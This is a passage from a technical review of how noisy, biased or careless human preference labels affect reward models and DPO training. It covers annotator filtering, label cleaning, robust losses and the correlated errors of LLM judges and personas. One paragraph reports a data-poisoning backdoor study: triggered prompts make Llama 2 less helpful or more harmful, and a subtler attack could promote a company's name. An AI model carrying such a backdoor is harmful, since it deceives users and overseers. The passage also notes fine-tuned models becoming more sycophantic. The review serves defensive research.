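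The company has to estimate μ, the rate at which attentive users choose the stronger model, from another source. If users choose the stronger model 60% of the time, they could all be attentive with μ at 60%, or they could be guessing at random on 80% of pairs with μ at 100%. Cai and Li propose having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ.

They tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and used DPO to train a policy on their labels. The table shows how often the policy beat its starting version.

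| How often the stronger model's response is better | No filtering | Filtering by estimated attentiveness | Filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The best share of users to remove depended on how many were careless. Removing too few left bad labels in, and removing too many left too little data.

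Real users would be harder to judge than simulated ones. The method assumes that everyone asks similar questions, so an attentive user whose questions are easy for both models looks like a guesser. So does someone who prefers the weaker model's style. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer response looks attentive.

### What filtering did to harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues used the 0-to-100 harm ratings in PluriHarms to examine what happens to a dataset when developers keep only its more consistent annotators. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they compared the spread of the person's ratings within the theme with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings varied about as much within the theme as in the random sets.

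They report that this filtering reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They determined majority verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt, either from everyone, from the more consistent half or from the less consistent half. Compared with draws from everyone, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% may combine both counts, which would fit a dataset of 150 prompts. If so, filtering alone changed about 11% of verdicts.

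Filtering reportedly moved the average rating by about 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves contributed the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65), so removing them makes the dataset stricter as well as less noisy. It's unclear whether the stricter ratings are better, partly because some annotators may score as inconsistent when they are being discerning. If a theme includes both mild and dangerous prompts, an annotator who tells them apart will give more varied ratings.

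Developers couldn't have screened out inconsistent annotators when hiring, because demographics, politics, religion, social media use and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Consistency scores also varied continuously, so the annotators didn't divide into a good group and a bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering annotators improves a reward model.

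### Does filtering remove minority views and keep shared biases?

The main objection to filtering annotators by agreement is that it treats unusual judgments as errors. If enough annotators share a bias, the filter keeps them and removes honest annotators who don't share it.

The length-biased annotators from earlier show how this happens. As before, honest annotators are right 75% of the time, and the better response is longer in half the pairs. The table shows how often each kind of annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague.

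| Share of annotators who are biased | Honest annotator's agreement | Biased annotator's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 55% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 59% | 65% |
| 40% | 58% | 70% |

When 10% of annotators are biased, a filter that removes the people who agree least with the others removes biased annotators before honest ones. Above 20%, it removes honest annotators first and makes the dataset more biased, even though the majority label doesn't become wrong until 33% on pairs where the better response is shorter. To detect this problem, the developer needs an outside standard, such as known-answer questions that experts have checked.

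*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the other half of the objection, the loss of minority views. The researchers looked for datasets that still included labels from known spammers, and only two of 22 candidates met their criteria. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 items, and separate quality checks had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers ranked annotators by average agreement and by two established reliability methods, then removed more and more annotators from the bottom of each ranking.

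The methods identified spammers most accurately when they removed 2% to 4% of annotators. In the survey, no method was more accurate than assuming that nobody was a spammer. When the methods removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average label moved away from the genuine annotators' average, and the range of opinions usually narrowed.

Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from genuine annotators. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, while the methods are mostly designed to detect random answers. A person who answers "no" to everything often agrees with others if "no" is the most common answer. This should matter less for preference labels if the developer randomises which response appears on the left, because someone who always clicks the same side then agrees with others no more often than someone who guesses.

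Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing very few people. Another option is to use checks that don't depend on agreement with other annotators. An annotator with unusual but stable tastes can pass a check that repeats questions, and known-answer questions are unlikely to exclude people for their tastes if attentive people of all tastes would answer them the same way. But the PluriHarms results show that even filtering people by how consistent their own answers are can favour one side of a dispute.

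A third approach is to model the minority instead of removing it. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a reliability model that estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators, so a systematic difference between groups doesn't count as error. In simulations, the model recovered most of the minority's labels even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. Its estimates for the minority were still less accurate than those for the majority, and their accuracy fell by an average of 4.2% as the rate of spam rose from zero to 25%. The developer also has to know which groups matter, and some items may have too few minority annotators for the model to tell a real difference from spam.

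Developers can also keep every label and train the reward model to predict disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way strongly favoured one response even when annotators were divided. They trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. These models were better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This approach preserves minority views but also careless labels, because a pair can look contested when annotators were just guessing.

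Whether a minority view deserves protection also depends on the annotators' role. In Coyne's terms, if their job is to extend the designers' judgment, the designers can remove people who apply different standards. If the annotators represent the public, removing people for disagreeing defeats the purpose of asking them.

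## Can wrong labels be cleaned or discounted during training?

Many preference datasets have one label per pair and no record of who gave it, so developers can't check individual annotators. They can instead drop or reverse labels that seem wrong, or use a training loss that gives suspect labels less weight. Both approaches can undo much of the harm from random mistakes, but they are far less reliable against a shared bias, because a model that has learned the bias will rate the biased labels as likely and the correct ones as suspect.

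### Finding suspect labels with reward models

A common way to look for wrong labels is to score both responses with a reward model and pick out the pairs in which the rejected response scores higher. In an early version of this method, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different orders. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

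To see whether low margins meant wrong labels, they sorted held-out pairs by margin and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54% of those near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. If GPT-4 is right, most labels with strongly negative margins are errors. Near zero, neither response is clearly better. In one such pair, both responses just asked the user what kind of running plan they had in mind. A quarter of the labels had negative margins, but some of those margins were close to zero, so it doesn't follow that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

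Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The two tenths with the lowest margins produced models that did worse than chance, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved accuracy. The next two tenths produced models that did about as well as chance. The remaining 60% provided most of what a reward model could learn. Wang and colleagues proposed reversing the labels that looked wrong and softening the ambiguous ones, so that the model doesn't become too confident in them.

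### Drop, reverse or keep?

Whether reversing a suspect label is better than dropping it depends on how often the suspicion is correct. Suppose a filter flags 200 of 1,000 labels on similar pairs, and the other 800 are all right. A dataset of n labels with flip rate ε is worth about as much as n(1 − 2ε)² clean labels, which gives these values:

| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Worth if kept | Worth if dropped | Worth if reversed |
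|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 846 | 800 | 462 |
| 40% | 706 | 800 | 578 |
| 50% | 640 | 800 | 640 |
| 65% | 548 | 800 | 740 |
| 90% | 410 | 800 | 922 |

Dropping flagged labels works best when about 26% to 74% of them are wrong. Reversing them works better only above that range, because each mistaken reversal turns a correct label into an error.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested this choice on real data with PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods. Ten combine one of five ways of finding suspect pairs with one of two fixes, which are to drop the pair or reverse its label. The other three drop examples based on prompt complexity, prompt variety, or how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

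They cleaned four datasets with each method, used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each cleaned dataset, and scored the resulting policies' responses with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods. The "committee" is a group of six public reward models.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
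|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop if most of the committee disagrees with the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse if most of the committee disagrees | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Drop if the whole committee disagrees | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Drop the lowest margins, using models trained on the dataset | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reverse the lowest margins | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
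| Drop if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse if GPT-4o disagrees | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Cleaning often lowered the score, and raised it in only 22 of 52 cases across all 13 methods and four datasets. Among the methods that can either drop or reverse labels, dropping raised the score in 13 of 20 cases and reversing in 3 of 20. Dropping labels that most of the committee rejected was the only method that helped on every dataset.

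Yeh and Li attribute the failure of reversing labels to poor prompts. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and found many such prompts, including a bare greeting and a request to describe products without any information about them. Both responses to a prompt like this tend to be generic or made up, so reversing the label doesn't help.

They also suggest that the committee beat GPT-4o because it removed more pairs in which both responses were bad. That is doubtful, because if six models voted at random on such a pair, four or more would reject the label only 34% of the time, while a single judge would reject it half the time. It seems more likely that the six models' mistakes partly cancelled out.

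Committee cleaning also worked with other training algorithms, raising the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and algorithm. Across five base models, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but only half the time on the other two datasets.

These results are less solid than they look. The pairs that the whole committee rejects are a subset of those that most of it rejects, yet on PKU-SafeRLHF dropping the smaller set halved the score, while dropping the larger set raised it by a third. That would be hard to explain if the dropped labels were simply errors, so scores may vary a great deal between training runs. For the methods based on margins, the researchers tried dropping or reversing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result, which favours those methods.

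Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare the policies on 200 prompts per dataset, but they counted ties as wins, so even a useless method could score above 50%. All 13 methods scored above 50% on UltraFeedback, although ten of them lowered the reward score. The datasets also have no answer key, so nobody can tell how many of the dropped labels were wrong.

### Softening labels and correcting the loss

Developers usually soften labels by label smoothing, which treats every recorded choice as only probably right:

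loss = (1 − α) × (loss for the recorded label) + α × (loss for the reversed label)

With α at 10%, the model fits a single label best by giving it a probability of 90%. The margin then stops growing at 2.20, so memorising the label lowers the loss by less. But on average, smoothing shrinks margins exactly as reversing another share α of the labels would, so it adds to the effect of flips instead of undoing it. If 20% of the labels are already flipped and α is 20%, the margins shrink as if 32% were flipped.

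Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second term instead of adding it. Their noise-corrected version of DPO, called rDPO, uses

loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss for the recorded label) − ε × (loss for the reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the flip rate that the developer assumes.

Suppose the margin between the two egg recipes is 1.5 in favour of the one that works. The ordinary loss is 0.20 for a correct label and 1.70 for a wrong one, so it averages 0.65 when 30% of labels are flipped. The corrected loss is −0.92 for a correct label and 2.83 for a wrong one. At the same flip rate it averages 0.20, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

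The correction holds only on average. It makes every label push harder on the margin, including the wrong ones, by an extra ε/(1 − 2ε):

| Assumed flip rate | Push from a correct label | Opposite push from a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| 45% | 4.68 | 5.32 |
| 49% | 24.68 | 25.32 |

If the assumed error rate is correct, the average push is 0.18 in every row. But at an error rate of 49%, that average is the difference between opposing pushes more than 130 times as large, so a slight surplus of wrong labels in a batch can send training in the wrong direction. At 50%, the formula divides by zero.

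Developers rarely know the flip rate, and overestimating it is riskier than underestimating it. If 80% of honest annotators prefer the working recipe and 20% of labels are flipped, the correct margin is 1.39. A developer who assumes no flips gets 0.75, and one who assumes 10% gets 0.97. Assuming 30% gives 2.94, and from 32% upward the margin grows without limit. If 95% of honest annotators agree on a pair, its margin grows without limit once the developer assumes 23%, three points above the true rate.

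A pair with only one label causes the same problem at any assumed error rate above zero, because the corrected loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Most pairs have only one label, so a large model that can memorise them can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening their margins.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from pairs in which they had flipped 40% of the labels. The original labels came from a sentiment classifier, and they left out pairs with similar scores. rDPO scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing did not help, scoring 0.83. Smoothing did help when they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.78 for the ordinary loss and 0.94 for the corrected loss.

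These conditions were favourable because the flips were purely random and the reviews differed clearly. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, which added no flips, rDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. On HH-RLHF, for example, rDPO scored 4.24 and DPO scored 6.00.

### Limiting the pull of labels that don't fit

Instead of correcting for an average flip rate, a loss can limit how hard any one label pushes. Bukharin and colleagues do this with a method called R3M, which gives each training pair its own adjustment, δ:

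loss = −log σ(margin + δ) + λδ, with δ at least 0

δ stays at zero for a label that fits the model and can grow to account for one that conflicts with it, with a penalty of λ per unit of δ. At the best value of δ, the gradient from any label on the margin is at most λ in size. With λ at 0.2, the gradient from the wrong label on the egg recipes falls from 0.82 to 0.20, while the gradient from the correct label stays at 0.18.

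R3M's guarantee doesn't cover an error rate that stays constant as the dataset grows, and the bound on the model's squared error shows why. If s of the n labels are wrong, the bound is proportional to

(4s + Ck) / n

where k is the number of possible prompt–response combinations and C is a constant. With 1% of labels wrong, 4s/n stays at 0.04 however large n becomes, so the bound never reaches zero. That doesn't show that the method fails.

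Bukharin and colleagues also tried R3M on three simulated robots. In the hardest test, they flipped the labels on the clearest pairs, where one movement was much better than the other. The scores below show performance as a share of what each robot achieved when trained on the true reward, averaged over the three robots.

| Labels flipped (clearest pairs first) | Ordinary loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|
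| 6.25% | 67% | 70% |
| 12.5% | 58% | 63% |
| 25% | 13% | 21% |

R3M helped a little at each level, but at 25% it recovered very little of the loss. On language tasks with the original human labels, it raised a Llama 2 policy's win rate against its starting version from 59.9% to 64.1% for HH-RLHF and from 57.7% to 62.1% for Reddit summaries.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, introduce Hölder-DPO, a loss that reduces a label's influence toward zero as its conflict with the model grows. They prove that DPO, label smoothing and rDPO all lack this property. In the formula they use for training, at the recommended setting, a wrong label on the egg recipes has exactly as much influence as a correct one. At a margin of −5, a label's influence falls to about 0.0003, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary loss.

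Hölder-DPO also estimates how many labels are wrong. If training effectively ignores the wrong labels, the model fits only the clean part of the data. Comparing the model's probabilities with the full dataset then gives an estimate of the share it doesn't fit. The developer marks that share of the labels as errors, starting with those with the lowest probability under the model.

The estimate depends heavily on a setting, γ, that controls how quickly the pull fades. Fujisawa and colleagues reused the film-review task, flipped 40% of the labels and varied γ:

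| γ | Estimated share of wrong labels | Share of flagged labels that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 (recommended) | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% |

At the recommended setting, the estimate was accurate up to a flip rate of about 20% and too low beyond that. A developer who doesn't know the true rate wouldn't know to set γ to 6 instead. The flags are more reliable than the estimated total, and because 93% of the flagged labels were wrong, reversing them would be worthwhile.

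Detection was nearly perfect on HH Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with preferred responses written by GPT-4, but that dataset is unusually easy. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels ranks 99% of the HH Golden test pairs correctly. In a harder test, on multilingual conversations with 40% of labels flipped, a 12-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO had a win rate of 64.7%, compared with 60.2% for DPO and 59.9% for rDPO.

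For the original HH-RLHF, the method estimates that about 25% of labels are wrong, and dropping those labels improved every training method the researchers tried. Bukharin and colleagues had used R3M to class only 1.2% of the same dataset as outliers, but that share depends on the choice of λ. Such estimates depend partly on how a method is tuned, so they are weak evidence of how many mistakes annotators made. Fujisawa and colleagues also found that in many of the flagged pairs, both responses gave information a chatbot should have refused to provide, so it may be unclear which label would be correct.

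### Errors that depend on the pair

All of these losses treat every pair alike, apart from how well the label fits. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipping-aware DPO, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from the responses' length, how predictable their text is and the size of the margin between them. The training loss is

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where p is the probability the policy gives to the recorded choice and ε is the estimate for that pair. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the flip estimates. A pair with an estimate of 50% has no effect, and above 50% training pushes against the recorded label.

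The table shows pairwise accuracy on unflipped UltraFeedback test pairs for a policy with a billion parameters.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

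The method did better with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which suggests that it had learned how the researchers chose the flips. They used the same kind of model to assign each pair a flip probability, then flipped every pair whose probability was above 80%. In the example they plotted, that probability followed the responses' average length almost exactly. Real annotators' errors are unlikely to be so predictable.

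The first row is the most informative because its labels came from the dataset itself. Accuracy was almost five points higher than with DPO, but the policy's win rate against its starting version was no higher than DPO's (66.9% versus 67.0%).

Flipping-aware DPO also can't model a simple length bias. Its features are the same whichever response the annotator chose, so it can learn that labels on long responses are unreliable but not that annotators favor the longer response.

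*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* presents SelectiveRM, a method for ratings of single responses. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. SelectiveRM matches the recorded ratings with the model's predictions, and the difference between two items depends on both the meaning of their texts and the value of their ratings. It matches only a set share of the data and ignores the rest. If nine similar egg recipes have good ratings and a tenth has a bad one, the bad rating is a poor match for the predictions and is left out.

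The researchers flipped labels in three datasets and trained a small network on an existing reward model's representations of the text. The network's R², the share of variation in the test labels that it explained, rose from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods reached 0.28, 0.46 and 0.75. When they varied the flip rate, the best share of data to match was roughly the share of correct labels, so this method also works best if the developer knows the flip rate.

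### When wrong labels look normal

Most of these methods depend on a model giving wrong labels a low probability. Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate of the contamination level requires that the probability a model would give flipped labels, if it knew people's true preferences, be almost zero when raised to the power γ. With γ at 2, this holds for a pair on which 95% of people agree (0.05² = 0.0025). It is a poor approximation at 75% agreement (0.25² = 0.0625) and worse at 60% (0.4² = 0.16).

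When people disagree about which response is better, these methods may treat the minority's preference as an error. If 70% of people prefer one response, an ordinary reward model learns a margin of 0.85. With λ at 0.2, R3M would learn a margin of 2.37, as if 91% of people preferred it.

A shared bias causes a more serious failure. In an earlier example, honest annotators picked the better response 75% of the time, some annotators always picked the longer one, and the better response was shorter in half of the pairs. Suppose a reward model fits those labels exactly, and the developer then drops or reverses every label that conflicts with the model's ranking.

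| Annotators who always pick the longer response | Wrong labels before cleaning | After dropping | After reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 35% | 39% | 50% |

Cleaning removes every error as long as the majority is right on every pair. Once more than a third of annotators are biased, it removes the correct labels on pairs where the better response is shorter. The developer would see no sign of this error, since every remaining label agrees with the model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes a similar limit of its own method, which may fail if errors resemble the consistent patterns of correct labels.

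A developer can reduce this risk by judging the labels with models that haven't trained on them. That may be one reason a committee of public reward models did better in Yeh and Li's benchmark than models trained on the dataset. But public reward models have their own biases, such as the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, so filtering with a committee of them could remove correct human labels.

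Correcting the loss for random flips, as rDPO does, doesn't stop deliberate attacks either. Fu and colleagues poisoned HH-RLHF so that Llama 2's responses would become less helpful or more harmful when a trigger appeared. The trigger lowered the quality score by an average of 28.6 points with rDPO, about the same as the 30.0 with ordinary DPO, although they describe rDPO as more vulnerable. The drop was smaller (22.7) with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

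rDPO offers little protection because it assumes the same flip rate on every pair, while the attacker falsifies the labels on triggered prompts and leaves the others alone. Outside reward models that have never seen the trigger should reject a label that favours a plainly harmful response. They would probably miss an attack that only adds a company's name to an otherwise good one.

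## Does a more varied pool of annotators or simulated personas protect the data?

A more varied pool protects a dataset if the new annotators make different mistakes from the old ones, because their errors then partly cancel and a shared bias can become ordinary noise. New annotators with the same bias add almost no protection. Simulated personas often share a bias because one language model, or a few similar ones, may play all of them.

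### What extra opinions are worth

Suppose five annotators each pick the better response 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least three of them are right 83.7% of the time, so a majority vote beats any one of them. If their mistakes are correlated, the error in their average opinion has a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ² is the variance of one annotator's error, n is the number of annotators and ρ is the correlation between two annotators' errors. Hiring more people shrinks only the second term. At ρ = 0.3, no number of annotators brings the variance below 30% of one annotator's.

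The last column of the table uses a simple model of that correlation. All annotators give the same answer on 30% of pairs, and that answer is right 70% of the time. They judge the remaining pairs independently.

| Annotators per pair | Majority right, unrelated errors | Error variance at ρ = 0.3 (one annotator = 100%) | Majority right at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 53% | 76% |
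| 5 | 84% | 44% | 80% |
| 9 | 90% | 38% | 84% |
| 25 | 98% | 33% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 30% | 91% |

By the same formula, n annotators are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, five annotators are worth 2.3 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth only 3.3. If more varied recruiting lowered ρ to 0.1, five annotators would be worth 3.6.

### When biases cancel

In an earlier example, 40% of annotators always picked the longer response, and the majority was wrong whenever the better response was shorter. Suppose half of those annotators always pick the shorter response instead. On every pair, one group is right and the other is wrong, so together they have the same effect as 40% of annotators guessing. The better response gets 65% of the labels whatever its length, and collecting more labels helps again.

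Recruiting people from many countries doesn't guarantee that their biases will cancel like this. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on the PRISM preferences, which came from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The fine-tuned versions wrote longer first replies than the original model (355 characters versus 306). An automated grader also scored them half a point higher for sycophancy, on a scale of 1 to 10, than the models without this training. When 530 of the same people returned to compare the models, they tended to favour longer and more sycophantic responses, so the fine-tuned models had apparently learned a preference that people in the varied pool shared.

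### More labels per pair, or more pairs?

Most developers have to choose between asking several people about each pair and buying single labels for more pairs. Take a budget of 5,000 labels from annotators who are right 70% of the time. The earlier formula, n(1 − 2ε)², gives the worth of the majority labels, with n as the number of pairs and ε as the share of majorities that are wrong:

| Labels per pair | Pairs | Majority labels that are wrong | Worth in clean labels |
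|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 30% | 800 |
| 3 | 1,667 | 22% | 538 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 16% | 454 |

If new pairs are free, one label per pair works better than three. If preparing a pair costs about as much as one label, the two approaches work equally well. For annotators who are right 95% of the time, three labels per pair are worth buying only if preparing a pair costs at least about nine times as much as a label.

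This explains why two experimental papers seem to disagree. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once each when examples are cheap and workers are good enough. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled noise to images of handwritten digits and found that as noise increases, relabelling old examples becomes more valuable relative to adding new ones.

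Language models produce responses cheaply, so collecting more pairs is usually worthwhile, provided the reward model can learn something from them. Each annotated pair for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data barely improved performance, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

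Developers still need some repeated labels to measure agreement and tell which pairs divide people. As a compromise, they can cancel the repeats that are unlikely to change the result. *Minority Reports* (2025) finds that this can cut annotation costs by 35% while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority labels. Because the method preserves the majority's labels, it doesn't correct the majority's mistakes.

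### Averaging simulated personas

Sprejer and colleagues trained two aggregators, small models that predict a rating from ten judges' scores, and compared several ways of turning personas' ratings into training targets for them. The table shows how much of the variation in each target the more interpretable aggregator explained.

| Target | R² |
|---|---|
| One of 14 personas, picked at random for each example | 0.575 |
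| Average of all 14 personas | 0.695 |
| The most predictable single persona (a student) | 0.693 |
| The least predictable single persona (a child) | 0.442 |
| GPT-4's original ratings in UltraFeedback | 0.625 |

Averaging helped because it removed the variation that came from picking a different persona each time. The aggregator couldn't predict that variation because it had no information about which persona had supplied a rating. If it captured the same underlying pattern in both cases, the drop from 0.695 to 0.575 implies that differences between personas made up only about 17% of the variation in ratings.

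The average of all 14 personas had a higher R², which means it was easier to predict but doesn't necessarily mean it was more accurate. The student persona alone was almost as predictable, so the higher R² is not evidence that variety improved the labels.

The study also did not test variety as a defence. The researchers corrupted personas only in the setup that picks one persona per example, and they did not vary the number or diversity of personas while doing so. Arithmetic suggests that averaging ratings across personas would reduce unrelated random errors but would not remove a shared bias. Suppose three of the 14 personas add unrelated random errors of up to 3 points to their ratings. Averaging all 14 would cut the error variance to a fourteenth of that from picking one persona at random. If the same three personas instead all gave long responses 2 extra points, the average would still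 rate every long response 0.43 points too high.

The study offers better evidence for learning how to weight judges. A plain average of the ten judges' scores reached an R² of 0.498, compared with 0.353 for the best single judge. A linear regression that only rescaled a simple score of this kind reached 0.544, and the best aggregator, which learned to combine all ten judges' scores, reached 0.578.

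The aggregators were also less affected by distorted judges than the plain average was. But those distortions were fairly easy to undo, because they stretched or shifted a judge's scale without changing the order of its scores. Learned weights also depend on the labels used to fit them. In this study the harmlessness judge contributed very little to the predictions, so a developer who adopted the weights would largely ignore its scores.

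### Do language-model judges make different mistakes?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for independent annotators to nine language models from seven families. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on one set of 1,000 language-inference questions, where the majority of 100 people defined the right answer, and 0.44 on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

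Personas played by the same model do no better. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) had 31 personas decide which of two stories was more like a third. Some were practitioners with a method, such as a postcolonial critic, and others were lay people, such as a taxi driver. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) used a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert to check whether evidence supported a text. The last three rows of the table apply the formula to the correlations from these two papers.

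| Judges | Average error correlation | Independent votes they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, language inference | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Nine models, preference pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 18 practitioner personas | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| 13 lay personas | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Three debating personas | 0.67 | 1.3 |

The debating personas took turns to speak, so they may have influenced one another. Their correlations also varied between datasets, from 0.29 to 0.98 for the skeptic and the advocate. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same language-inference questions would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it is only a rough comparison.

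The majority vote of the nine models was right on 92.7% of the preference pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single model and the 99.5% that independent judges would have reached. Methods that weight judges by reliability, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between actual and independent voting. Unanimity was also weak evidence, since the models were wrong on 9% of the language-inference questions where all nine agreed.

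Using models from different companies helped surprisingly little, since the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from two companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 71 leaderboard models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so replacing old judges with better ones may not make their errors independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

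Upravitelev and colleagues gained some accuracy from voting. With Google's Gemma model, the average persona was right 71.9% of the time and the majority of 31 personas 74.5%. Had the personas' errors been independent, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. Pooling personas from three models raised accuracy nine points above that of the pool's average persona, but most of that gain came from outvoting the weakest model. The pooled majority scored 75.2%, less than one point better than the majority of Gemma's personas alone.

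Their results also show the trade-off in choosing personas. The practitioners were slightly less accurate individually than the lay people (71.0% versus 71.7%), but their errors were less correlated and their majority vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% versus 75.3%). With only 200 questions, a difference that small could be due to chance.

As with human annotators, agreement checks miss shared mistakes because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, an internally consistent error leaves no contradiction. Even a different kind of automated judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models made correlated errors when grading against a rubric.

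### How closely personas imitate people

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.99. But when they read a real participant's conversations and tried to pick that person's favourite model, they were right only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

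The simulated users favoured long and sycophantic responses about as much as people did, but a response's position on the screen influenced them far more than it influenced people. Mixing them into a human pool would therefore do little to offset people's bias toward length, and would add a position bias unless the developer randomised the order.

Personas also tend to exaggerate differences between groups and understate differences within them. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), standard personas follow their party's line too closely. The usual fixes make their answers unstable, so on one model a simulated population appeared to change its opinions about twice as much as real people did. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that personas brought average survey answers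 closer to people's, but the range of answers stayed too narrow. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) rejects the claim that simulating people one at a time produces realistic distributions of opinion.

Giving a model a persona may not make it agree better with people. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), 1,200 simulated annotators with 24 different profiles judged the sentiment of city images. The most common answer from five runs without a persona agreed with people at least as well as the simulated annotators did.

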